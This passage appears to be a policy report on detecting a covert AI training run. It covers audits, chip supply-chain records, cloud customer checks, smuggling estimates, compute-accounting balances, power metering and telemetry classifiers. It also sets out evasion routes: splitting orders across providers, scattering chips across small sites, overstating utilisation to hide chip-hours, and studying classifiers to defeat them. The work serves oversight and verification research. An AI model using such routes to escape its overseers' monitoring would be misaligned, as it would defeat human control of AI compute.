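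Even a clean audit might not expose the example run. Financial auditors test samples and look for errors large enough to mislead someone reading the accounts. The Pentagon has $4.9 trillion in assets, and the example run's machines would make up about 0.03% of that. An auditor could correctly approve the whole department's accounts without ever looking at the invoice for the chips. An auditor who did look at it could confirm that the agency paid the right price without checking whether anyone had authorised the training.

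The intelligence agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014, but according to the House Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027, only one has received a clean audit. That agency is probably the NRO, which The Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon fails its financial audit for sixth straight year* lists among the seven Pentagon units that passed in 2023. If so, the agency that had the worst accounting scandal of the 1990s now has the best audit record, which suggests that pressure from Congress can work.

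GAO's study of AI contracts is closer to what an overseer of training would need. Its staff examined 13 AI purchases in depth, covering 44 contracts and other agreements signed between 2018 and early 2025. They chose the four Pentagon purchases after reviewing a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. This shows that Congress's auditor can use classified records to choose projects to inspect. But the list came from the Pentagon, and GAO used it to find examples, so the study is not evidence that the list was complete. The study also did not cover the CIA.

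GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, and all four agreed to start. They could use the exercise to agree on better contract terms, such as requiring every AI supplier to state the chip-hours it used for training. An auditor would then have a figure to check even when the agency was buying a finished service.

### A programme that existed only on paper

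In October 2026 David Rush, a former senior CIA official, pleaded guilty to a fraud that cost the government about $194 million. He invented government authorities, including a special access programme, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Federal Employee Pleads Guilty to Defrauding the Federal Government* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme* (2026) reports that he routed about $145 million through a contractor to a front company and used a second fake activity to obtain gold. The front company bought four luxury properties in Florida. Rush tried to release another $100 million from a government contract, according to KSL's *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty*.

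The $145 million is slightly more than the rent for the example run. Rush was stealing, whereas a covert run would need many more people and a supplier that delivered real computing. But the case shows that one trusted official could move that much money on the basis of a programme nobody had authorised.

Secrecy rules seem to have helped Rush. People familiar with the investigation said before the plea that he had formally admitted two colleagues to the fake programme, which stopped them from discussing it with anyone else. The Spokesman-Review's *CIA officer accused of stealing gold allegedly created fake 'black box'* reports that one of them transferred millions of dollars under a fake contract. Finance officers can normally ask a colleague about a payment they doubt, but inside a special access programme they may be able to ask only the person who set it up. A simple safeguard would be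 to require finance officers to check a central register of such programmes, held outside them, before paying.

On 20 July, before Rush's plea, the House Intelligence Committee approved a broader remedy, an intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would prohibit the agencies from concealing financial information from the congressional intelligence committees. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) cites the Rush case as evidence that it is needed. The bill describes the amount of intelligence funding missing from budget papers as "significant", according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The bill also directs agency leaders to give Congress the full cost of every programme, project and activity.

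The ban would be most useful against a run that an agency's leaders knew about and left out of their budget papers. It would make the omission unlawful, so a committee would not have to prove that the training was illegal or dangerous. It would do less against someone like Rush, because leaders can't report a payment they don't know about. His own agency found the fraud through an internal investigation. The bill's requirement for better financial systems might do more to catch a run hidden from an agency's leaders.

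Neither measure is certain to become law. Federal News Network notes that the same committee's proposals on open-source intelligence were dropped from the final act the year before. Even if the new provisions survive, a complete and accurate budget could still list the example run as $140 million of cloud computing, and the committee would still need to ask what the computers were doing.

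## Tracking purchases of AI chips and cloud computing

An agency can describe a training run as "cloud services" in its budget, but it still has to get the chips from a supplier. The companies that make, sell and rent out AI chips keep their own records for tax, warranty and customs purposes. For the example run, an overseer would search those records for 32,500 chips, or for orders totaling 70 million chip-hours.

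### From the factory to the data centre

Almost every advanced AI chip passes through a handful of companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes the processors and also dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can currently make frontier AI chips in a secret factory. An overseer may therefore be able to count chips where they are made. The table shows the records that should be kept on them after that.

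| Handover | Usual record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory to packaging plant | Number of chips made for each designer | TSMC; the designer, such as Nvidia |
| Packaging plant to server maker | Serial numbers, test results, invoice | Packaging company; designer; server maker |
| Server maker to reseller | List of the chips in each server; invoice; export papers if the server crosses a border | Server maker; reseller; customs |
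| Reseller to owner | Order, payment, delivery address, warranty | Reseller; owner |
| Owner to data centre | Delivery log, position in the building, repairs | Owner; operator of the building |

An overseer could in principle use the serial numbers to follow all 32,500 chips, but no single company has records of the whole supply chain. The chips become harder to trace after they leave the server maker. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Nvidia and similar companies count a chip as sold when they deliver it to their immediate customer, which may only be assembling servers. Their sales figures don't show who ends up with the chip, and it may not be used for weeks or months after the sale.

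An overseer can find missing chips by comparing records from two points in the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing would be more than enough for the example run. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

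Repairs create more records after delivery. Meta had roughly one hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours when it trained Llama 3.1, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). At that rate, the example run would have about 1,400 failures. Many wouldn't require a new chip, but each warranty claim would give the seller a serial number and probably an address. To avoid such claims, an operator would have to buy spares in advance.

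### Checks on cloud customers

Someone who rents computing time receives no chips, so the overseer has to rely on the cloud provider's customer file and bills. A careful provider follows a process that banks call "know your customer". The provider confirms the customer's legal identity, finds out who owns the company, checks those names against sanctions lists, and makes sure the payment comes from the same company. It also asks what a large order is for, and asks again if the customer's use suddenly grows.

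A single order for 32,500 chips would attract attention at any provider. If the operator split the order among ten providers, each would rent out 3,250 chips for 90 days and receive about $14 million at $2 a chip-hour. None would have much reason to suspect a large training run.

Rahman compares this to "structuring", in which someone breaks up a payment to stay below the amount that a bank must report. American banks report cash transactions above $10,000 to a bureau of the Treasury, whose analysts can combine reports from different banks. No comparable office collects records of computing orders. If one existed, its analysts could look for orders at different providers that have matching dates and come from customers with the same owner and source of money. Finding a common owner has become harder since March 2025, when the Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report who really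 owns them.

The comparison with banks is imperfect because structuring is a crime, whereas using several cloud providers is normal. OpenAI, for example, gets its computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A set of matching orders would therefore justify an inquiry but would not prove wrongdoing. Customer checks are also weaker against a government, which can give a front company genuine identity papers and a plausible bank account.

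### The rules in late 2026

No general American rule appears to require cloud providers to identify everyone who rents AI chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, issued in 2023. The proposal would not have covered American agencies or contractors anyway.

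Export controls restrict sales of chips more tightly than their use. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers may generally rent advanced chips located outside China, provided the use isn't prohibited and the customer isn't on a sanctions list. Selling the chips to China requires a licence. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered applications case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The Center for a New American Security (2026) explains that the rule caps shipments of each chip at half the number American customers have bought, and calculates that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s.

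An application for a licence to export AI chips names the buyer and the quantity, but a sale within the United States does not require a licence. The US government may therefore have better records of chips sold lawfully to a buyer in Shanghai than of chips sold to a contractor in Virginia.

Two bills in Congress aim to keep computing power from foreign buyers, so neither would help Congress learn what an American agency had bought. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by spring 2026, would reward people who report export violations. The Remote Access Security Act, which a congressional committee has recommended, would restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips through the cloud.

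### How many chips have a known owner

Since no public register lists the owners of AI chips, Epoch AI estimates who owns them. Its researchers first estimate total sales from companies' earnings reports, industry analysts and the press. They then divide the total among owners, using chip sellers' disclosures and reports of large purchases. Where the inputs are uncertain, they run the calculation many times with different values to get a range.

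Koopmanschap and Barten find that these data assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to a named company. Another 1.12 million went to Chinese buyers as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these chips too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

The researchers divided up totals rather than following individual chips, and an error in a total can be far larger than the number of chips used in one training run. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 Epoch removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from the count, around 5% of the world total, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category.

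Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal who is using it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If an agency rented the 32,500 chips for the example run from one of these companies, all of them would have a known owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers use, but only as a total for each company, which doesn't identify a particular run.

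Epoch AI looks for the buildings in a separate project. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% of chips located is out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the project covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity across 86 sites in September 2026, and 46% on 3 December. The December figure could be from 30% to 79%, because the world total is uncertain too.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the researchers work:

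1. They find a possible site through news reports, company announcements or satellite pictures of newly cleared land.
2. They look for permits. Data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application may give the number of buildings and the owner.
3. They count the cooling units and fans in satellite pictures and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. This shows roughly how much power the computers use.
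4. They work out the likely type of chip from the owner and the opening date, then divide the power by what each chip needs.

About 80% of the researchers' power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For the example site, that would mean an estimate between roughly 23,000 and 46,000 chips, even if they guessed the chip type correctly. They could tell that the site was large, but could easily miss 10,000 extra chips.

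The example site draws 42 megawatts and might not be in the database, because Epoch AI warns that the database could miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Some larger sites are also hard to judge from above. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggling is the best evidence of determined buyers' ability to get around the current controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Epoch AI reached that figure by combining two estimates of the same flow.

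The first estimate is based on public allegations of chip diversion, mostly from indictments and newspaper investigations, which cover about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Half of that computing power comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through another company. The prosecutors say that this company had nowhere to store or use so many servers, so comparing its orders with its buildings might have exposed the scheme early.

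The researchers then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because studies suggest similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate starts with dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. After adjusting for 2025 and for chips that never pass through a dealer, it estimated about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

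The two estimates are close, but they are less independent than they look because both rely heavily on journalists and several smugglers appear in both sets of cases. The share of smuggling that becomes known is also mostly a guess. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and that range alone could change the first estimate eightfold.

### Could inspectors find 98.5% of the chips?

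In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a much more optimistic estimate. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down AI and inspect each other's data centres under an arrangement called Plan A. Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the project estimates the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors would find the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

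The project also estimated that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, and both sides had competent people, China would get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States clear evidence. The central estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers them later. This share is small only because, in the scenario, about 200 million H100-equivalents exist by the start of 2029, roughly ten times the stock at the end of 2025.

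In a discussion below *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the project wrote that a hidden effort would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement. The project estimates about a 10% chance that a hidden effort would build AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040. It puts the chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously weakened at around 50%.

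The figure of 98.5% is an estimate of what two cooperating governments might achieve with full access to companies' records, so it is a poor guide to what an overseer could find now. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers have already moved twice as many chips into China as the remaining 1.5%, and the customer records for those chips may lead no further than a front company. Inspectors could still find many of them if the buyers installed them in large data centres. But 98.5% looks too high if the buyers were preparing to hide them.

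One reader of *AI 2040* objected that counting chips would not be enough, because researchers might discover a method for training a superhuman model on modest hardware. Plan A would slow research into better methods, but it would also make much of that research public, so a hidden project could use the results. *AI 2040* mainly replies that computing power drives most progress, so a hidden project with little of it would advance slowly. This reply is reasonable for the next few years, but it would become weaker the longer the agreement lasted, as methods gradually improved.

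Other critics worry about surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers by listing whom Plan A would regulate: chip factories, their customers (such as Google) and data centres. All would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would also publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. A legislature could use such a register to look for its own government's secret runs, but only if the law didn't exempt national security agencies.

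### When the paper records fail

If someone has falsified the sales records or moved the chips since the sale, an overseer can look for the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

The difference is mainly in the cooling. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. That much cooling equipment looks unusual from above on a building of that size, since only about 3% of small and medium-sized commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of very large ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre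 container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

The limit of 10,000 comes from a single test of software that recognises data centres in satellite pictures. The software identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching an entire country for one, and Epoch AI's more cautious figure of 100 megawatts partly reflects that difficulty.

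Electricity records can narrow the search because a data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters and paper mills. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts, so the example site would not stand out by its power use alone. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the electricity company's records. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be close to the building, so they can help check a suspected site but not find one.

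Concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The example site falls within that range, though satellite images should show it clearly if nobody concealed it. If the same chips were divided among six or seven buildings, each building would draw less than 10 megawatts and could escape notice without any disguise.

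### Training spread over many small sites

Developers normally put their chips in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then send the others a compressed summary of its changes. The sites average the changes and continue training.

Rahman modelled how far an operator could take this under a proposed treaty that would make owners register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. He assumed ordinary internet connections and up to about two years of training:

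| Size of run | Unregistered sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 4,700 | $3.8 billion |

Spreading out the hardware roughly triples the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run and raises the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run far more. About 4,000 H100s in one building could do the work of the example run in two years. At the $45,000 a chip assumed earlier, they would cost about $180 million, a twentieth of Rahman's figure. The scattered run would also produce a worse model, because small sites can't hold a large one. Rahman estimates that the model would be only as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre.

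These results go well beyond what anyone has publicly done. The largest public run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of the compute in the example, and Rahman considers the estimates above 10²⁶ especially uncertain. The example also loses so much efficiency because its sites are tiny. An operator with six sites of 5,000 chips and fast connections between them would lose much less, so dividing a run among medium-sized buildings is the more realistic danger.

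Scattered sites are hard to see from above, but each one creates more records, because someone has to buy the chips, rent the rooms, pay for electricity and send people to install and repair the machines. Rahman argues that financial investigators could easily detect purchases worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars by a private company in a market economy. He also expects more people to report a scattered run, since thousands of sites require a much larger workforce than one data centre. Inspectors who found one site could use its records to look for others.

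He rates a chip registry that verifies locations as highly effective against private developers but only moderately effective against states. He rates whistleblower programmes high against private developers and low against states, whose employees may be beyond the reach of a foreign programme. Monitoring internet traffic would be nearly useless against either. Most chips already in use can't report their location reliably, so a registry would have to rely on declarations and inspections for years.

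Rahman also recommends that registration rules count a site's memory as well as its speed. That would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ run by about half. An operator that could already afford $31 million might well pay the extra, but it would need more sites and staff, which would leave more records.

### The example run beside the gaps

The table compares the example run with the main uncertainties. Where a source counts several kinds of chips, the table counts each chip as one H100, so the comparison is approximate.

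| Uncertainty | Size | Multiple of the example run's 32,500 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips not assigned to a named company | 4.5 million | 138 |
| Chips that might remain untraced after more work (Koopmanschap and Barten) | About 1 million | 31 |
| Epoch AI's correction of April 2026 | About 1 million | 31 |
| Smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 9 to 49 |
| 1.5% of the stock at the end of 2025 | About 300,000 | 9 |
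| AI Futures Project's central estimate of a future hidden stock | 1.5 million | 46 |
| Smallest unconcealed site that satellites mostly detect | 10,000 | 0.3 |

To find the example run, an overseer needs a specific lead, such as an invoice, a building or an employee, which it can then follow through the supply records. Adding up the world's chips and looking for a shortage won't reveal the run, because even the AI Futures Project's 1.5% would leave room for nine such runs at once.

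Totals are more useful for detecting a frontier-scale run. A run 25 times the size of the example would need about 810,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all AI chips smuggled to China through 2025, so a shortage that large would be much harder to explain as an error.

### Hiding purchases from a legislature or from a rival

An American agency that hid the example run from Congress could buy or rent the chips lawfully, so Nvidia, the server maker and the cloud company would all have accurate records. Committee staff could request those records, check building permits and question electricity companies. Since five companies own 71% of AI computing capacity, questioning those five alone would cover most of the places where the run could have happened. The main obstacles would be that contracts could contain secrecy clauses and that customer files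 could name a contractor instead of the agency.

A government hiding a training run from a rival has more control over the evidence. It can order its companies to keep quiet, close its airspace to foreign aircraft and withhold electricity records. The rival can still use satellites, spies and supplier records from its own territory or friendly countries. Those records would be less helpful if the chips were made in the country hiding the run. For example, Epoch AI assigns Huawei's AI chips to China without dividing them among buyers. The smuggling estimates are also relevant to this case, because the smugglers were hiding the chips from Washington and didn't need to hide them from Beijing.

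The same evidence can therefore be useful to one overseer but not the other. If an American agency trained its model in one of Amazon's existing data centres, Chinese satellite images would show a building that analysts already knew about. Only Amazon's customer records would show that the agency was using it.

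## Checking a data centre's declared work against its capacity

Customer records can lead an overseer to the building that houses an agency's chips, but they don't show what the chips computed. To check that, an auditor can draw up a balance for one site over one period, with every term in chip-hours:

Unexplained compute = installed chip-hours − idle time − maintenance − declared work

| Term | Meaning | How an auditor can measure it | How an operator can misreport it |
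|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chip-hours | Chips on site × hours in the period | Count the chips; compare serial numbers with invoices and delivery dates | Leave out a room or a delivery |
| Idle time | Hours in which a working chip has no job | Power meters; the log that assigns jobs to chips | Record busy hours as idle |
| Maintenance | Hours in which a chip is broken, switched off or under test | Repair tickets, warranty claims, orders for spares | Leave repaired chips on the repair list |
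| Declared work | Chip-hours spent on reported jobs | Job logs, checked against the size of the models and data | Overstate how long jobs took, or report jobs that never ran |
| Unexplained compute | Whatever remains | Subtraction | Any of the above |

A chip that has a job but is waiting for data counts as working, so the waiting shows up as low utilisation instead of idle time.

Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours by putting an electricity meter on the unit that feeds each server. Tamper-evident packaging and cameras would protect the meter, and inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

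Declared work is harder to check because the operator writes the job log. An auditor can calculate how many operations a declared job needed, but must know the utilisation to convert that into chip-hours, and utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations. On H100s, the run would take about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation but only 5.6 million at 50%. An operator that claimed 40% and achieved 50% would have 1.4 million chip-hours left for undeclared work.

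One remedy Baker and colleagues propose is to assume that the operator worked efficiently and credit each job with only the chip-hours a well-run site would have needed. An honest but inefficient operator would then fail the check. To reduce such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest using a utilisation that developers achieve in practice (around 50% is common in training) and helping slower operators to improve. The auditor would still have to re-run samples of the declared work to make sure it took place.

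### Why a large estate can hide more

The example run's 70 million chip-hours are 8% of a year's capacity at a site with 100,000 chips, but only 0.8% for an operator with a million. The table assumes chips are idle 10% of the time and under maintenance for another 5%.

| Millions of chip-hours in a year | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 876 | 8,760 |
| Idle | 88 | 876 |
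| Maintenance | 44 | 438 |
| Declared work, reported honestly | 674 | 7,376 |
| Unexplained | 70 | 70 |
| Overstatement of declared work that would hide the run | 10.4% | 0.95% |
| Largest standard error that would still expose the run | 2.4% of capacity | 0.24% of capacity |

The standard error is the typical size of the mistakes in the whole balance. The last row assumes that the auditor raises a false alarm in 5% of clean years and has a 95% chance of catching the run. To meet both conditions, the run must be at least about 3.3 times the standard error.

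Uncertainty about utilisation could easily exceed these limits. At the smaller site, an operator that claimed 40% utilisation but achieved 45% would free about 75 million chip-hours, enough for the whole hidden run. An operator with a million chips could free enough by achieving only 40.4%. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. On the larger estate, such ordinary variation could amount to more compute than the hidden run would use.

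An auditor can improve the odds of detecting a covert run by balancing each site separately every quarter. A run kept at one site of 100,000 chips would take up about a third of that site's capacity for 90 days. But an operator with ten such sites could split the run equally among them, so that it used only about 3% of each site's capacity for the quarter. Adding the sites together wouldn't necessarily help. If each site's annual balance had a standard error of 21 million chip-hours, the standard error of the total would be about 67 million if the sites' errors were independent, and 210 million if every site used the same wrong figure for utilisation.

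A frontier-scale run, 25 times the size of the example, would still stand out because it would need 1.75 billion chip-hours, or 20% of the annual capacity of a million H100s.

### How nuclear inspectors balance their books

Nuclear inspectors have long used a similar calculation. They divide a plant into areas and compare what each should contain with what they find there. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation:

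MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is the material unaccounted for, PB the stock at the start of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the stock at the end. If an area starts with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40, sends out 35 and ends with 103, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for.

For countable items such as fuel rods, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and the department says any other result needs investigating. Powders and liquids rarely balance exactly because every measurement has some error. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, its total could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. A data centre with many chips has the same problem, because a small percentage error in measuring its work can amount to a lot of computation.

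Inspectors reduce the problem by sealing containers and filming storerooms. Baker explains that if the seals and cameras show that nobody has touched some material, its last count still stands. Inspectors also compare buildings with their declared floor plans, arrive at short notice and choose items at random.

Baker adds that even a false declaration can help inspectors, because it commits a state to details they can check. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as filtering acid. Similarly, if an agency claims that 5,000 chips were under repair in March, its auditor can check their serial numbers against the repair orders.

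### Rebuilding South Africa's past production

An overseer who learns of a secret run years later had no chance to seal anything beforehand. Inspectors faced this problem in South Africa when they tried to check how much bomb material an uninspected enrichment programme had made. VERTIC (2021), a British organisation that works on verifying treaties, calls this the only practical experience of trying to do so. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion, from its natural level of about 0.7%.

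South Africa accepted full inspections in 1991. According to an account published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, the country had by then secretly taken its bombs apart and melted the uranium into ingots, which it presented as its opening stock. Inspectors could weigh the ingots, but they also had to find out whether South Africa's plants had ever made more.

South Africa supplied a history of what its plants had received, produced and transferred, and offered the operating records of its closed pilot enrichment plant. In September 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that its team had welcomed the records but considered them insufficient. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk admitted that the country had built nuclear weapons. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes a large effort in which inspectors used operating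 and accounting records from the time and visited closed plants.

The records were useful because enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If the leftover uranium contained 299 kilograms of it, the other 412 must have gone into the product, enough for about 458 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. If the operator declared only 400 kilograms of product, inspectors would know that roughly 58 kilograms were missing.

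In September 1993 the IAEA found that the actual figures for South Africa's pilot enrichment plant balanced, within the usual uncertainties. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that inspectors were still checking whether the country had declared all its low-enriched uranium. According to South African History Online, officials had destroyed records of the weapons programme, which made the reconstruction harder. But the enrichment plants' operating records had survived, and the inspectors' balance depended on them.

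Much of this method would work in a data centre. Chips can be counted, so an inventory of them should balance exactly. If an agency says 10,000 chips will stand idle for a year, an inspector can seal the racks instead of monitoring them. Daily logs that engineers wrote for their own use are also good evidence, because years of entries are hard to invent later without contradicting other records.

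Unlike uranium enrichment, computation leaves no material that an overseer can measure afterwards. The uranium that South Africa enriched in the 1980s still existed in 1993, as did the material left over from the process. An overseer who arrives after a training run has to rely on readings taken during it, so the meters have to be in place before anyone suspects a secret run.

### What an energy reading can prove

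Every operation uses energy, so a trusted power meter might seem a good way to measure how much work chips have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how well this would work against an operator who cheats. They divide the energy into three parts:

Total energy = declared work + hidden work + overhead

The auditor sees only the total energy used, and the energy needed for one operation varies widely. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, changing the number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and the values being multiplied changed it by a further factor of almost two. The auditor has to accept any total that an honest job could have produced, so an operator that does its declared work with less energy can use the difference for undeclared work.

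Kimpson and colleagues measured hidden work as a share of what the chip could do at top speed in the declared number format. Even if the auditor has a perfect meter and can confirm the format, the share could be as high as 1.16. It can exceed one because some formats run twice as fast as others. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit that assumes everything favours the cheat at once. In paired tests on a real chip, they hid a share of 0.41 without raising the energy total. Declaring more work allows more to be hidden, until too little of the machine is left free. The most work can be hidden when declared work takes up 42% of capacity.

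The limit falls to 0.34 if the auditor can also re-run the declared work and knows what clock speed the chip ran at. It falls to 0.059 if the auditor can also assume that the hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads the researchers measured, and that the chip was never cold. But no outside auditor can yet check the clock speed reliably, and without that information the limit stays at about 1.

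Even a share of 0.059 might be too much. At top speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the same share applied to them, which nobody has shown, an operator could hide almost two runs the size of the example in that time. The auditor would do better to check only the run's own 90 days, because the run would take up 13% of top-speed capacity over that period and exceed the 5.9% limit. At 0.34, the run could escape notice over either 90 days or a year.

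These figures come from single A100s, using energy readings from the chips themselves. Kimpson and colleagues give no figures for a whole facility, where the meter would also pick up cooling. Their results suggest that a meter is better for checking idle time than declared work. In their tests, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, far less than a busy one, so an operator could not easily pass off a busy chip as idle.

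### How training differs from serving users

An auditor who can't measure the amount of work precisely may still be able to tell what kind it is. In training, chips run a batch of data forward through the model, then work backwards to calculate how each weight should change. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. The chips then exchange results before starting the next batch. In a large run, thousands of chips compute intensively and pause together, roughly once a second.

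Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, and it needs only the forward step. Requests arrive at irregular times, so power use normally has no steady rhythm.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier, a program that sorts work into types, to detect such differences. It uses nine once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. The readings don't include the model or its data, so the method would be easier to accept at a secret site.

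The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, each using one to eight chips. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They had disguised 421 of the training runs. The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs it had not learned from. It caught 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the non-training runs. At a site where 100,000 chips were doing no training, it would produce about 3,000 false flags at any moment, so an auditor would need to look for large groups of chips that stayed flagged for hours.

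Rahman and Tajdari also alternately improved the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. Accuracy averaged 92% on kinds of disguise missing from the classifier's training data, but dropped to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied how the classifier worked. Once the classifier was trained on examples of those disguises, it detected them all. It also detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips together.

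They conclude that the defender has the advantage. That seems fair for disguises the defender has seen, but the operator of a covert run wouldn't supply examples. They also argue that training needs about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, and that no disguise can remove this difference. This helps only if the auditor knows how much text the chips processed, which the operator may also be lying about.

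The method also depends on readings that nobody has tampered with. A cloud company could use it to check a customer, including an agency, because the customer normally can't alter the readings. An agency that owned its machines could alter them. Rahman and Tajdari say that the chips would then need protected sensors, signed data and a way to prove that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

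### Finding training in a building's power use

A meter on the building's power supply avoids the need to trust the chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to find the once-a-second rhythm of training in a whole facility's power use. The rhythm drifts because slow or overheated chips delay the rest, so the researchers borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. Their software splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

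In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so an ordinary electricity bill would not be detailed enough.

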